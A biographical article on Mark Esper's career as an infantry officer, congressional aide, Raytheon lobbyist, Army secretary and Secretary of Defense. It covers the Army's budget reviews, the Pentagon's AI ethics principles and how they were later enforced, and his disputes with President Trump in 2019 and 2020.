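# The career of Mark Esper, from West Point to Secretary of Defense

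## Soldier, congressional aide, lobbyist and Army secretary, 1986–2019

Mark Esper, a former American infantry officer, was Secretary of the Army from November 2017 and Secretary of Defense from July 2019 until President Trump dismissed him on 9 November 2020. He was born in Uniontown, Pennsylvania, in 1964. After leaving active duty in the mid-1990s, he spent two decades in Washington, first mainly as a congressional aide and later as an industry lobbyist.

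Both of Esper's high offices are civilian posts. The Secretary of the Army runs the Department of the Army. In written answers to senators, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Mark Esper* (2017), Esper described the duties as recruiting, training, organising and equipping soldiers so that the combatant commands have the forces they need. Those commands are the military headquarters that conduct operations, and they are directed by the Secretary of Defense, not the Army secretary. The Secretary of Defense is second only to the president in the military chain of command, and the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force report to him. According to *Dr. Mark T. Esper*, a profile by the McCain Institute, a think tank, the Army job covered over 1.5 million soldiers and civilian employees and about $180 billion a year, and the defense job covered nearly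 3 million people and $740 billion.

### Infantry officer

Esper graduated from West Point, the Army's officer academy, in 1986. After Ranger and Pathfinder training he joined the 101st Airborne Division, which specialises in air assault, using helicopters to land infantry behind the enemy's front line. He later called the division's operation in the 1991 Gulf War "the deepest air assault into enemy territory at that point in history", in a speech covered in the Association of the US Army's *AI, Robotics Could ‘Change Character of War’*. He said the division moved three brigades more than 350 miles in 96 hours and cut off the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force.

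Those figures describe the whole division, in which Esper was a junior officer. His own role is a little unclear. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, supported his confirmation in the Congressional Record's *Executive Calendar* (2017). Reed said that Esper had led a rifle platoon and "subsequently deployed" to the war, but a few paragraphs later praised his experience as a platoon leader "at the front". Esper told senators that the deployment lasted seven months. His decorations include the Bronze Star and the Combat Infantryman Badge.

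He later commanded a rifle company in an airborne battalion at Vicenza, Italy, that was part of a NATO rapid reaction force, and then worked as a war planner on the Army staff in the Pentagon. After ten years on active duty, he moved to the Virginia National Guard and later the Army Reserve. The Department of Defense's official biography, *Mark T. Esper*, records another eleven years of part-time service. He retired as a lieutenant colonel in 2007, so he was also a part-time officer for most of his time as a congressional aide.

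### Washington posts, 1996–2010

His first civilian job, from 1996 to 1998, was chief of staff at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He spent the next four years working in Congress. He was legislative director and senior policy adviser to Senator Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, and a senior staff member of the Senate's Foreign Relations and Governmental Affairs committees. In 2001 he became policy director of the House Armed Services Committee, which writes the House's version of the annual defence bill.

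From 2002 to 2004 he worked in the Pentagon under President George W. Bush as Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Negotiations Policy. The office handled arms control and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear and other weapons. He then went back to the Senate, where until 2006 he was national security adviser to Bill Frist, the Republican majority leader.

He then moved to industry, spending 2006 and 2007 at the Aerospace Industries Association, the trade body for aircraft and weapons makers, as chief operating officer and executive vice president for defence and international affairs. He was national policy director for Fred Thompson's short presidential campaign of 2007–08. In the same period he sat on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on how trade with China affects American security. From 2008 to 2010 he held two jobs at once at the U.S.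 Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, running its intellectual property centre and covering Europe and Eurasia. He also finished a doctorate at George Washington University in 2008, with a dissertation on how Congress shaped American nuclear forces between 1947 and 1968.

### Raytheon and the conflict-of-interest dispute

In July 2010 Esper joined Raytheon, a missile and radar maker that was then the third-largest US defence contractor, as vice president for government relations. He stayed until 2017. The best account of his work there is his testimony at his first confirmation hearing, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nominations* (2017). He said he spent the "overwhelming majority" of his time on the business side of the company, reviewing programmes, but agreed with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, that he had overseen basically everything Raytheon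 lobbied on.

He named three Army programmes on which he had personally lobbied Congress in the previous two years. The first was the Patriot air-defence system. He supported the Army's budget request for its radar and pressed the Army to develop the next radar faster, because Raytheon thought it could deliver early. The second was JLENS, a tethered balloon with radars to protect the Washington area, which had ended by the time he testified. The third was a new version of the Distributed Common Ground System, the Army's intelligence network. Congress wanted a purely commercial product, and Raytheon wanted traditional defence firms to be able to compete. Earlier in the hearing, the committee's chairman, John McCain, had listed that network among Army programmes on which he said the country had wasted about $40 billion.

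McCain's objection to Esper's background was that too many nominees in general came from the defence industry, and he had told the administration he would support no more beyond those already under discussion. Esper had promised him in a letter to recuse himself from Raytheon matters and not to seek or accept a waiver. Warren pointed out that Esper's ethics letter set a one-year recusal while the White House ethics pledge required two, and Esper confirmed that his would last two years. When she asked him to extend it for his whole time in office, he said he did not see "that being a problem right now", then told her that this was not a yes and offered to revisit the question in a couple of years. The Senate confirmed him by 89 votes to 6.

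The question came back in July 2019, when Trump nominated him for Secretary of Defense with four months of the recusal left to run. The Los Angeles Times' *Esper criticized for industry tries, but appears headed for confirmation* (2019) reported that Raytheon owed Esper between $1 million and $5 million in deferred pay, in equal instalments over ten years, starting after November 2022. He would therefore oversee a company that still owed him money. In a letter to the government's ethics office, he promised to stay out of any matter with a "direct and predictable effect" on Raytheon's ability to pay him, unless he first obtained a waiver. The promise was narrow, since an ordinary contract award would hardly affect whether a company of Raytheon's size could pay one former executive, and so would probably fall outside it.

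Warren asked Esper for three commitments at the hearing, and he refused all three, according to the transcript in the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Questions Defense Secretary Nominee Mark Esper’s Refusal to Fully Recuse Himself* (2019). He would not extend the recusal through his term, although Patrick Shanahan, the previous acting secretary, had done so for Boeing. He also would not rule out asking for a waiver, or promise to stay off defence contractors' payrolls for four years after leaving government. Warren said the arrangement "smacks of corruption".

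Esper said that career ethics officials at the Pentagon had advised him against extending the recusal and that his staff already screened Raytheon business away from him. He submitted a letter in which the Pentagon's ethics officer stated that Esper had never requested or received a waiver. He also objected to what he saw as a presumption that anyone from the corporate world is corrupt. Republicans took his side and cited President Obama's appointments from industry (Bertuca, 2019, *Questioned about Raytheon ties, Esper and GOP point to Obama picks*).

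The ethics officer's letter settles less than it seems to, because anything Esper's screening memo allowed would have needed no waiver. Warren had already complained, in the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Senator Warren Sends Letter to Acting Secretary of Defense Mark Esper* (2019), that the memo let him attend meetings about Raytheon and take part in certain matters affecting it. Her objection was to what the rules would permit. She did not point to any decision in which Esper had favoured Raytheon during his twenty months at the Army, and she wrote afterwards that she did not question his sincerity. Still, Esper seems to have promised less in 2019 than in 2017, since he declined to repeat for the more powerful job the no-waiver pledge he had given McCain.

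### The Army Vision and Futures Command

Esper became Army secretary on 20 November 2017. He testified that only a third of the Army's brigade combat teams, the basic fighting units of a few thousand soldiers each, and a quarter of its combat aviation brigades were ready. He said that fighting a near-peer enemy in that state would carry "significant risk". The Army also had a poor record with new equipment. McCain complained of a battlefield communications network that had cost over $6 billion and still did not meet soldiers' needs.

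Esper told the committee his three priorities were readiness, modernisation and efficiency, with efficiency freeing money and people for the other two. In mid-2018 he turned these into the Army Vision, a statement of where the service should be by 2028. It called for more than 500,000 active-duty soldiers (the Army had 476,000 when he was nominated), promotion based more on talent, a new command for modernisation, and a search of the Army's own budget for money to pay for these changes. The Vision followed the 2018 National Defense Strategy, in which the Pentagon made competition with China and Russia its main concern after seventeen years of fighting insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq.

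The new command, Army Futures Command in Austin, Texas, addressed the problem of divided responsibility for new weapons. Separate parts of the Army wrote the requirements, did the research, managed the contract and ran the tests. Requirements grew, managers moved on, and nobody was accountable for the result. At the hearing, Esper proposed bringing all these people together at the start with a "warfighter in charge", keeping the requirements stable, settling for an "80 percent solution" that the Army could upgrade later, and building prototypes early. Futures Command put most of this work under one general.

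Its working units were eight cross-functional teams. Six matched the Army's modernisation priorities, which were long-range artillery and missiles, combat vehicles, aircraft, communications networks, air and missile defence, and soldiers' personal equipment. The other two dealt with virtual training and with alternatives to GPS.

Esper created Army Futures Command as secretary, as his own website and the McCain Institute both say, but much of its design was already in place. The general order setting it up, the U.S. Army's *Establishing Futures Command* (2018), made permanent eight teams that an Army directive had created as a pilot on 6 October 2017, almost a month before Esper's hearing. At that hearing, McCain said the Army had announced the six priorities "last month", and Esper said the Army's recent steps were in the right direction. Esper added the decision to build a permanent command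 around these teams and priorities, and a way to find the money.

### Night court

The Army found the money through a line-by-line budget review that staff nicknamed "night court". Esper reportedly began it in early 2018, when the staff could not find enough to fund the new priorities. He had them rank some 500 existing equipment programmes by importance, then justify funding each ahead of the new ones. Each programme's sponsors had to defend it in front of the leadership. "If it didn't survive -- it was out," said Ryan McCarthy, the Army's under secretary, as quoted in *Army FY20 budget proposal realigns $30 billion* (Suits, 2019).

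The judges were often the four most senior people in the Army: Esper, McCarthy, the chief of staff General Mark Milley, and his deputy General James McConville. *FY20 budget will fund childcare, family initiatives* (Sheftick, 2019) reports that Esper told a Senate subcommittee the deliberations took 50 hours. That is an average of six minutes for each of 500 programmes, so most can have had only a brief review.

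They cancelled, cut or delayed 186 programmes. Bloomberg's *Army's Five-Year Plan Outlines a $25 Billion Shift in Weaponry* listed the main ones. The Army ended a family of heavy trucks, an explosive-detection system, a guided mortar round and a mission-planning system for aircraft. The larger sums came from buying fewer of things it meant to keep:

- the latest version of the Bradley, a tracked troop carrier: $1.95 billion over five years
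- the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, a better-protected successor to the Humvee: about $1 billion
- upgrades to the Chinook heavy transport helicopter: $932 million

The Army planned to replace the Bradley, for example, a vehicle from the early 1980s, so upgrading it took money from its successor. Stopping the upgrades made sense if the successor arrived roughly on time, but a delay would leave soldiers with older Bradleys for longer.

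Bloomberg also gave the five-year funding for each priority before and after the review:

| Priority | Previous plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range artillery and missiles | $1.0 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Combat vehicles | $5.4 billion | $14.7 billion |
| Advanced helicopters | $0.69 billion | $5.38 billion |
| Communications networks | $8.2 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Air and missile defence | $5.68 billion | $9.65 billion |
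| Soldiers' equipment | $1.4 billion | $5.93 billion |

McCarthy said the money would also pay for more missile batteries and for manning combat brigades at 105 per cent of their official strength, to allow for illness and casualties.

The usual figure for the money night court freed up is over $31 billion, and reports of the time mostly support it, though they vary. Esper announced $25 billion in October 2018 and called that a low estimate. Breaking Defense's *2020 Budget* (2019) took $31 billion from a talk McCarthy gave in February 2019. Suits, writing about the same talk for the Army's news service, put the figure at nearly $30 billion and recorded McCarthy's breakdown of about $22 billion in cuts or terminations and $8 billion in "cost avoidance", meaning spending the Army would no longer need. When the budget came out in March, Breaking Defense's *Army Lumbers Into Future* (2019) gave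 $32.8 billion. Bloomberg stayed with $25 billion, although the increases in its own list add up to about $32 billion. Bertuca and Tressel (2019) then obtained internal documents, reported in *Army 'Night Court' deep cuts revealed as Esper eyes expanding process Pentagon-wide*, that itemised $15 billion in programme eliminations and reductions, out of $25 billion taken from older weapons.

The $31 billion figure is a reasonable summary of what the Army planned to move, but "savings" is a loose word for it, because the Army asked for $182 billion for 2020, the same as the year before. The shift was also mostly still only planned. Esper said a "big chunk" would move only in 2023 and 2024, when the Army expected to start buying the new weapons. Later budgets could undo it. Breaking Defense noted in March that the 2020 request for buying equipment fell slightly, from $22.1 billion to $21.8 billion.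 The clearest early change was in prototypes, where funding more than doubled to $2.9 billion.

Congress was less pleased than the Pentagon. Lawmakers had asked the services to make choices, but cuts eliminated jobs in particular districts, and MacKenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute predicted that lawmakers would "love and hate it at the same time". Federal News Network reported that Senate appropriators objected to the Army ending programmes without telling the committees in advance, and asked for a full list and justification with the next budget. Mark Cancian, a defence budget analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explained that the Army kept revising its plans outside the normal yearly cycle, so congressional staff could not examine where money was coming from and going. He also gave the Army's defence, that it needed to drop old systems faster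 than the budget cycle allows.

The Army repeated the exercise for its 2021 budget, eliminating 41 programmes and reducing 39. When it published the list in February 2020, McCarthy had succeeded Esper as secretary. McCarthy called the second round "much more tepid", according to Military.com's report, *Army Releases Full List 80 Programs It Plans Kill or Trim Back* (2020). The Army had presumably cut the largest and easiest targets in the first round.

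### The Army AI Task Force

At his 2017 confirmation hearing, Esper imagined driverless supply convoys replacing the scores of trucks that soldiers had driven from Kuwait to Baghdad during the Iraq war, and said the private sector was in many ways ahead of the military. On 2 October 2018 he signed a directive creating an Army Artificial Intelligence Task Force within Futures Command.

Colonel Doug Matty (2020), its former deputy director, listed its jobs in a later talk. It was to find the machine-learning projects scattered around the Army, work out how to extend them across the service, review policies that got in the way, build a test bed and plan how to manage people with the right skills. It would also support the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had created in 2018 to spread AI across the armed forces.

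The Army activated its AI task force on 1 February 2019 at Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre in Pittsburgh. The university would be the hub, and other universities and companies would join later, according to Maderer's *Carnegie Mellon Hosts Activation of U.S. Army AI Task Force* (2019). Neither side disclosed the money involved. At the ceremony Esper said AI would let soldiers "think and act faster" and could in some ways lift the fog of war, WITF's *CMU, U.S. Army Partner To Create AI For Future Wars* (2019) reported. He also said that the first to succeed with it would keep a decisive edge for years. The launch made some people uneasy, as the military news site Task & Purpose reported in *The Army Launched Its AI Task Force and Its Making People Nervous*.

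The task force started fairly modestly, with equipment maintenance and logistics, situational awareness, and disaster relief as its first priorities. By March 2019 it had begun pilots to speed up security clearances and to analyse images, according to *Army leaders discuss benefits, challenges with AI systems* (Kimmons, 2019). The image work was probably the closest of these to the battlefield. By August, a month after the Senate confirmed Esper as Secretary of Defense, task force staff were also working on aircraft maintenance and on software to help the Army match people to jobs.

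## Secretary of Defense: China, budgets and artificial intelligence, 2019–2020

### Acting secretary and confirmation

Esper became acting secretary of defense on 24 June 2019. The department had not had a Senate-confirmed head since Jim Mattis left at the end of 2018. Mattis's deputy, Patrick Shanahan, ran it for almost six months and then withdrew from consideration for the permanent job, and Trump chose Esper, his Army secretary, to replace him.

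Three weeks later Esper had to step aside. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act generally bars people from temporarily filling a post while the Senate considers them for it. It makes an exception for someone who was the first deputy for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy, but Esper had been secretary of the Army. When his nomination reached the Senate on 15 July, he returned to that job, and the Navy secretary, Richard Spencer, ran the Pentagon for eight days. The Senate confirmed Esper on 23 July by 90 votes to 8. The vote was almost as lopsided as the one in 2017, despite Warren's objections over Raytheon.

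At Esper's hearing on 16 July, Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, asked him about his main technology priorities. Esper replied, "Different people put different things at number one; for me, it's artificial intelligence," according to Defense Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Top Technology Priority for SECDEF Nominee Esper*.

### The National Defense Strategy and the budget

As secretary, Esper worked to carry out the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which he had inherited from Mattis. The strategy ranked China first and Russia second among the country's rivals, and called for a more lethal force, stronger alliances and reform of the department's spending. Esper kept that ranking. In November 2019 he said the country had been "asleep at the switch" about China for some time and had to prepare for high-intensity conflict on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

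For the third task, Esper extended the Army's "night court" budget reviews to the Pentagon agencies and offices outside the Army, Navy and Air Force. This defence-wide review began in August 2019. In early 2020 the Pentagon told Congress that the review had freed about $5.7 billion for the 2021 budget. That was less than 1 per cent of total defence spending, though the review did not cover the services' own budgets.

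Esper ranked AI first among technologies, but the Pentagon's budget request for 2021 set aside about $0.8 billion for it and $3.2 billion for hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The comparison is a little unfair, since software costs less than missiles and some AI work was part of other programmes. He put AI first because he thought it would also improve the way forces used and maintained hypersonic and laser weapons. In the same conversation he said he would probably put people ahead of any technology. The Pentagon could not match private salaries for AI specialists, and he called its personnel system a product of the industrial age.

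### The case for AI

Esper made these remarks in November 2019 at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created the year before. The transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, is the fullest statement of his case. He began with the Gulf War, in which he had served. American forces had beaten a Soviet-equipped army in days, using laser-guided bombs, stealth aircraft and, for the first time on a large scale, GPS. Esper saw the victory as proof that new technology can decide a war.

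His next example showed rivals catching up. On 11 July 2014, Ukrainian battalions gathering about five miles from the Russian border noticed Russian drones overhead. Cyberattacks hit their command and communication systems, and then artillery killed dozens of soldiers, wounded hundreds and destroyed most of their armoured vehicles, all within minutes. Nothing in Esper's account of the attack required AI, though, so it seems to be better evidence for the value of drones and massed artillery.

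He then repeated a claim he had made at the launch of the Army's AI task force, that the first country to master AI would keep a military edge for years. China had said it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. Esper said that China hoped to skip a generation of weapons, for instance with cheap, long-range unmanned submarines to offset American naval power. Chinese manufacturers were already selling drones advertised as fully autonomous and capable of lethal strikes. He also saw China's surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, as a sign of what it would do with AI.

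The claim that the advantage would last is the weakest step in Esper's argument, and he supported it mainly with comparisons to the Gulf War and the space race. Rivals needed decades to copy stealth, which came out of secret military programmes, but AI comes mostly from private companies, as Esper himself stressed. In a second long speech on AI in September 2020, *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*, he said the Pentagon needed to be "fast followers" of industry. If the Pentagon can follow quickly, other armed forces perhaps can too, and being first would then matter less than he suggested.

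Esper needed help from industry, which had most of the AI talent, but parts of it were reluctant. In 2018, after employees protested, Google had decided not to renew its contract on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone video. Esper accepted in 2019 that American companies, unlike Chinese ones, could choose whom they worked with. But he said that armed forces around the world would use AI anyway, and that the question was whether authoritarian governments would dominate it or American industry and the military would work together to lead in "responsible AI research and application".

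Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on autonomous weapons policy, had objected to this kind of race talk a few months earlier. In *Killer Apps* (2019), an article in Foreign Affairs, he argued that the fear of falling behind was more dangerous than falling behind itself, because it would push every country to field unsafe systems.

Scharre also expected armed forces to use AI, but he worried about how much testing they would skip. Esper's point that they will use AI anyway rebuts engineers who hope to keep AI out of war by refusing to help, but it doesn't address Scharre's concern. Esper gave a better answer in his 2020 speech, where he promised "rigorous standards for testing and fielding", though these only help if the Pentagon keeps to them when a rival seems to be ahead.

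### Where the human decides

Esper gave his most concrete example when he took questions in 2019. In a tank today, he said, the crew look out over the battlefield and call out enemy targets, with some help from sensors. He then imagined a tank in which AI reads all the sensors at once:

1. It scans the horizon constantly.
2. Within milliseconds it separates civilian trucks from enemy vehicles, and tanks from lighter fighting vehicles.
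3. It works out which of them has its turret pointing at the crew, and which is the most immediate threat.
4. It turns the gun towards that target.
5. The "man in the loop" decides whether to pull the trigger.

The AI would search for, identify and rank targets and aim the gun, and a human commander would decide whether to fire. This would not be an autonomous weapon, because it could not attack without that decision, but the decision would depend heavily on the AI's work. If the software mistook a civilian truck for a fighting vehicle, the gun would already be pointing at the truck, and the commander would have to catch the mistake in the few seconds that the system is supposed to save. Esper did not discuss how much time the commander would have or what the commander could check.

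The example was nevertheless stricter than Pentagon policy. A 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, still in force when he spoke, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not require a person to approve each shot.

In September 2020 Esper stated the idea as a general rule: "AI's role in our lethality is to support human decision-makers, not replace them." He had just praised an AI system's "resounding victory" over an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had run the contest and planned one with real aircraft for 2024. The two statements are in tension, since a dogfight leaves a pilot little time to approve what the software does. Esper never made the rule binding while he was secretary, and he discussed autonomous weapons again as a private citizen in 2026.

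### The five principles

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers then chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, drafted the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and approved the draft on 31 October 2019. Days later Esper told the AI commission that he was "very pleased" with it. He saw it as reaffirming principles that the Pentagon had applied to other systems for many years, rather than as imposing new restrictions. He approved an edited version on 21 February 2020, and the Pentagon's news service announced it the following week (Lopez, 2020, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*).

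The five principles require the following:

- Responsible: staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology well enough, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
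- Governable: engineers build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that the department can disengage or switch off if they misbehave.

The Pentagon softened the board's draft in places. The board wanted the department to "avoid" unintended bias, but in the final text the department committed only to minimising it, which is probably more realistic. The board also wanted a way to shut down systems that showed "escalatory" behaviour, which could make a conflict worse, but the final version left out the word "escalatory".

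For Esper's tank, the reliability principle would mean testing the software on the vehicles and terrain the crew would encounter. The traceability principle would help an investigator find out why the software mistook a truck for a tank. But none of the five principles sets an acceptable error rate or specifies who can stop a project that doesn't meet them.

In his September 2020 speech Esper said that since February the Pentagon had set up a Responsible AI Committee of leaders from across the department. The JAIC, which by then had more than 200 staff, had started a nine-week course, Responsible AI Champions, for people directly involved in delivering AI. A six-week pilot course for over 80 of the officials who buy weapons and equipment would begin the next month. The week after the speech, the JAIC would launch the AI Partnership for Defense with military and defence organisations from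 more than ten countries, to work on building ethical principles into AI development. These were small first steps for a department of nearly 3 million people.

Esper also said that the U.S. military was the first to adopt ethical principles for AI, and the Pentagon repeated the claim in 2025 in CDAO's *Responsible AI*.

### Enforcement

Critics immediately saw the problem with enforcement. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, told the Associated Press in February 2020 that she worried the principles were partly "ethics-washing". She pointed out that the word "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways.

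Under the next administration, the Department of Defense reaffirmed the principles in a May 2021 memo, which also set out six broader tenets for putting them into practice, including oversight, testing and the workforce. A 2022 plan broke the tenets down into 64 tasks.

The best evidence on what followed is an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets grew out of the earlier ethical principles but had the status of a memo, "not a department instruction."

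GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after it went into use. The answers suggest uneven compliance more than open disregard, but ten projects is a small sample compared with the 378 uses of AI the Pentagon reported in February 2026, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

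By February 2026, the Pentagon had also filled only three of the ten posts it had authorised for its Responsible AI Division in 2023. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks by April 2026. The council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had interfered. The Pentagon agreed to define the council's role and address the staff shortage, but NPR found that it had done neither by 22 October.

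### The JAIC's successors and the 2026 strategy

The JAIC lasted four years. In 2022 the Pentagon closed it and moved its work into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The new office also absorbed a team of software specialists, the department's chief data officer and a data analytics programme called Advana. The CDAO's head reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the office under the under secretary for research and engineering. The stated purpose was to speed up AI adoption (Congressional Research Service, 2025, *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*).

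A larger change came on 9 January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, signed a new AI strategy. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, released it three days later. Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force, starting with seven projects that include drone swarms and AI agents for managing battles. He wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers".

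In this strategy, Hegseth described a race and wanted to draw on private companies, as Esper had in his speeches. But Esper had presented high ethical standards as one of America's advantages over China, whereas Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is close to the attitude Scharre had warned about in 2019.

Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI". In a speech at SpaceX on 12 January he said "Gone are the days of equitable AI", and defined responsible AI as truthful systems that the department uses securely and within the law. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* covered the speech for the department. Hegseth was attacking diversity programmes, but the equitable principle of 2020 concerned the wider problem of unintended bias, which could include software that misidentifies some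 groups more often than others. Defense One (2026) noted that the strategy did not mention the ethical use of AI.

The strategy did not cancel Esper's principles. It directed the CDAO to align all existing AI policy with the new memo, and in October 2026 GAO still described responsible AI as the Pentagon's way of implementing the five principles. The principles appear to remain formally in place, but because they rest on a memo rather than a law, the new board could presumably waive them for a particular project.

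Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had been the JAIC's first director, told Breaking Defense (2026) that a concurrent reorganisation of the Pentagon's technology offices looked good on paper but blurred the lines between them, and that he expected friction.

The companies had meanwhile become much less reluctant. Hegseth's strategy required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", so that suppliers could not set their own limits. Later in 2026, eight companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

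In May 2026 Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, the JAIC's successor, told a House subcommittee that its systems had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. His testimony, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), is inconsistent about how much faster the work had become. In one place he said that targeting had gone from days to seconds, and in another that coordinating it had gone from weeks to hours. He said, much as Esper had, that people make the decisions, but he did not mention the ethical principles.

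On 13 November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. In its official announcement, reprinted by Soldier Systems (2026), it attributed the change to a presidential direction to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the government. Existing programmes and partnerships were to continue. Vincent (2026) explained in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name does not mean the office has reached a new technical milestone and does not change existing rules on AI. The office also removed details of its structure from its website, which by late November listed only Stanley and his deputy. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and targeting.

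## Disputes with President Trump, dismissal and memoir, 2019–2022

Esper told the House January 6 Committee, which investigated the 2021 attack on the Capitol by Trump's supporters, that he could not recall Trump giving him any particular priorities when he took over the Pentagon (*Interview of Mark Esper*, 2022). The two men clashed over specific cases in which Trump wanted to intervene in military discipline, use soldiers against protesters or bring troops home quickly.

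### The Gallagher case

The first open dispute, in November 2019, concerned Edward Gallagher, a Navy SEAL. A military jury had acquitted him of murdering a wounded Islamic State prisoner in Iraq but convicted him of posing with the body. Trump reversed Gallagher's demotion. The Navy then planned a review board to decide whether he could keep his Trident, the pin that marks a SEAL. The Navy had revoked 154 of these pins since 2011, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Justice, honor, politics*.

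Trump publicly backed Gallagher, but on Friday 22 November the White House agreed to let the board meet, as McLaughlin and Martinez reported in *Pentagon chief Mark Esper fires Navy Secretary Richard Spencer* (2019). The same day, Esper learned that Spencer, the Navy secretary, had privately offered the White House a deal in which Gallagher would retire with his pin. Esper fired Spencer that Sunday for making the offer without telling him.

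Spencer later admitted that he had not told Esper about the offer, but his parting letter to Trump suggested a different reason for his removal. He wrote that Trump deserved a Navy secretary "who is aligned with his views", according to KQED's *Navy Secretary Richard V. Spencer forced out amid controversy over SEAL case*. Trump tweeted that Gallagher would keep the pin, and Esper said the next day that Trump had ordered him to stop the review. Esper had a sound reason to fire Spencer, who had negotiated without his knowledge. But Esper had wanted the Navy to finish its process without interference, and Gallagher got the outcome that Spencer had offered.

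### The Oval Office meeting of 1 June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, by kneeling on his neck. Protests spread across the country, most of them peaceful, though some led to looting and arson. By the morning of 1 June, twenty-nine states had called up their National Guards, the part-time forces that normally serve under state governors, and the capital's own Guard was also on duty. There had been three nights of violence in Washington, with more than 420 arrests and 150 injured police officers. General Milley, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer, gave these figures at a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 9 July 2020, published as *Department of Defense Authorities and Roles Related to Civilian Law Enforcement* (2021).

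Esper testified in 2022 that Trump wanted to send up to 10,000 active-duty troops into the capital. This would have required invoking the Insurrection Act, the 1807 law that lets a president use such troops for domestic law enforcement. Esper, Milley and Attorney General William Barr argued that the police should lead, with the Guard in support. Barr offered up to 5,000 law enforcement officers, and Esper offered to match them with Guardsmen.

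Esper thought Trump was still close to giving the order, so he also offered to move part of the 82nd Airborne, an Army paratroop division, to bases outside the city in case the Guard arrived too late. He then told Milley that these soldiers were not to go any further without his personal authorisation. Milley told the House hearing that about 1,700 active-duty troops went on alert near Washington and that none of them confronted protesters. The Guard force grew to just over 5,000 within a few days, with units from 11 states.

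Barr and a White House spokeswoman, Alyssa Farah, later denied that Trump had asked for 10,000 active-duty troops. Barr said Trump had wanted them on standby. Records from the time confirm the troop movements but don't show exactly what Trump asked for that morning. That evening, he publicly threatened to send the military into states whose governors did not restore order.

### "Battlespace" and the walk to the church

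Straight after the meeting, Trump held a call with the governors. He told them he had put Milley "in charge", although Milley had just explained to him that a chairman advises and has no command authority. Esper then urged the governors to call up more of their own Guardsmen, saying "we need to dominate the battlespace". Retired commanders, including Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected to his calling American cities a "battlespace".

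Two days later Esper said the word was ordinary Pentagon language for an area of operations, and that in retrospect he would have chosen another. He told the January 6 committee that he had wanted the governors to use their own forces so that Trump would have no reason to send active-duty troops. The transcript of the call fits this explanation, since Esper pointed out that only two states had called up more than 1,000 Guardsmen. But the governors could not have known his reason, and on the same call Trump was telling them to "dominate".

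Early that evening, police used smoke canisters and pepper balls on peaceful protesters around Lafayette Park, next to the White House, Good Morning America reported. Trump then walked across the park with Esper, Milley, Barr and others to St. John's Church, where he held up a Bible for the cameras. Rioters had damaged the church by fire the night before.

Esper said he was on his way to an FBI command post when the White House called him back to brief the president. When he arrived, he learned that there was no meeting and that Trump wanted him to come and see the damage. His public account of what he knew changed within a day. According to The Hill, he said on 2 June that he had expected to talk to troops and look at a vandalised bathroom in the park. On 3 June he said he had known they were going to the church but had not known about the photographs.

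Esper told the January 6 committee that he had moved towards the back of the group to avoid the situation, but an Associated Press photograph in The Intercept's *Mark Esper Waited Two Years to Tell Us Trump Wanted Troops* (2022) shows him standing in front of the church with Trump, Barr and three other officials.

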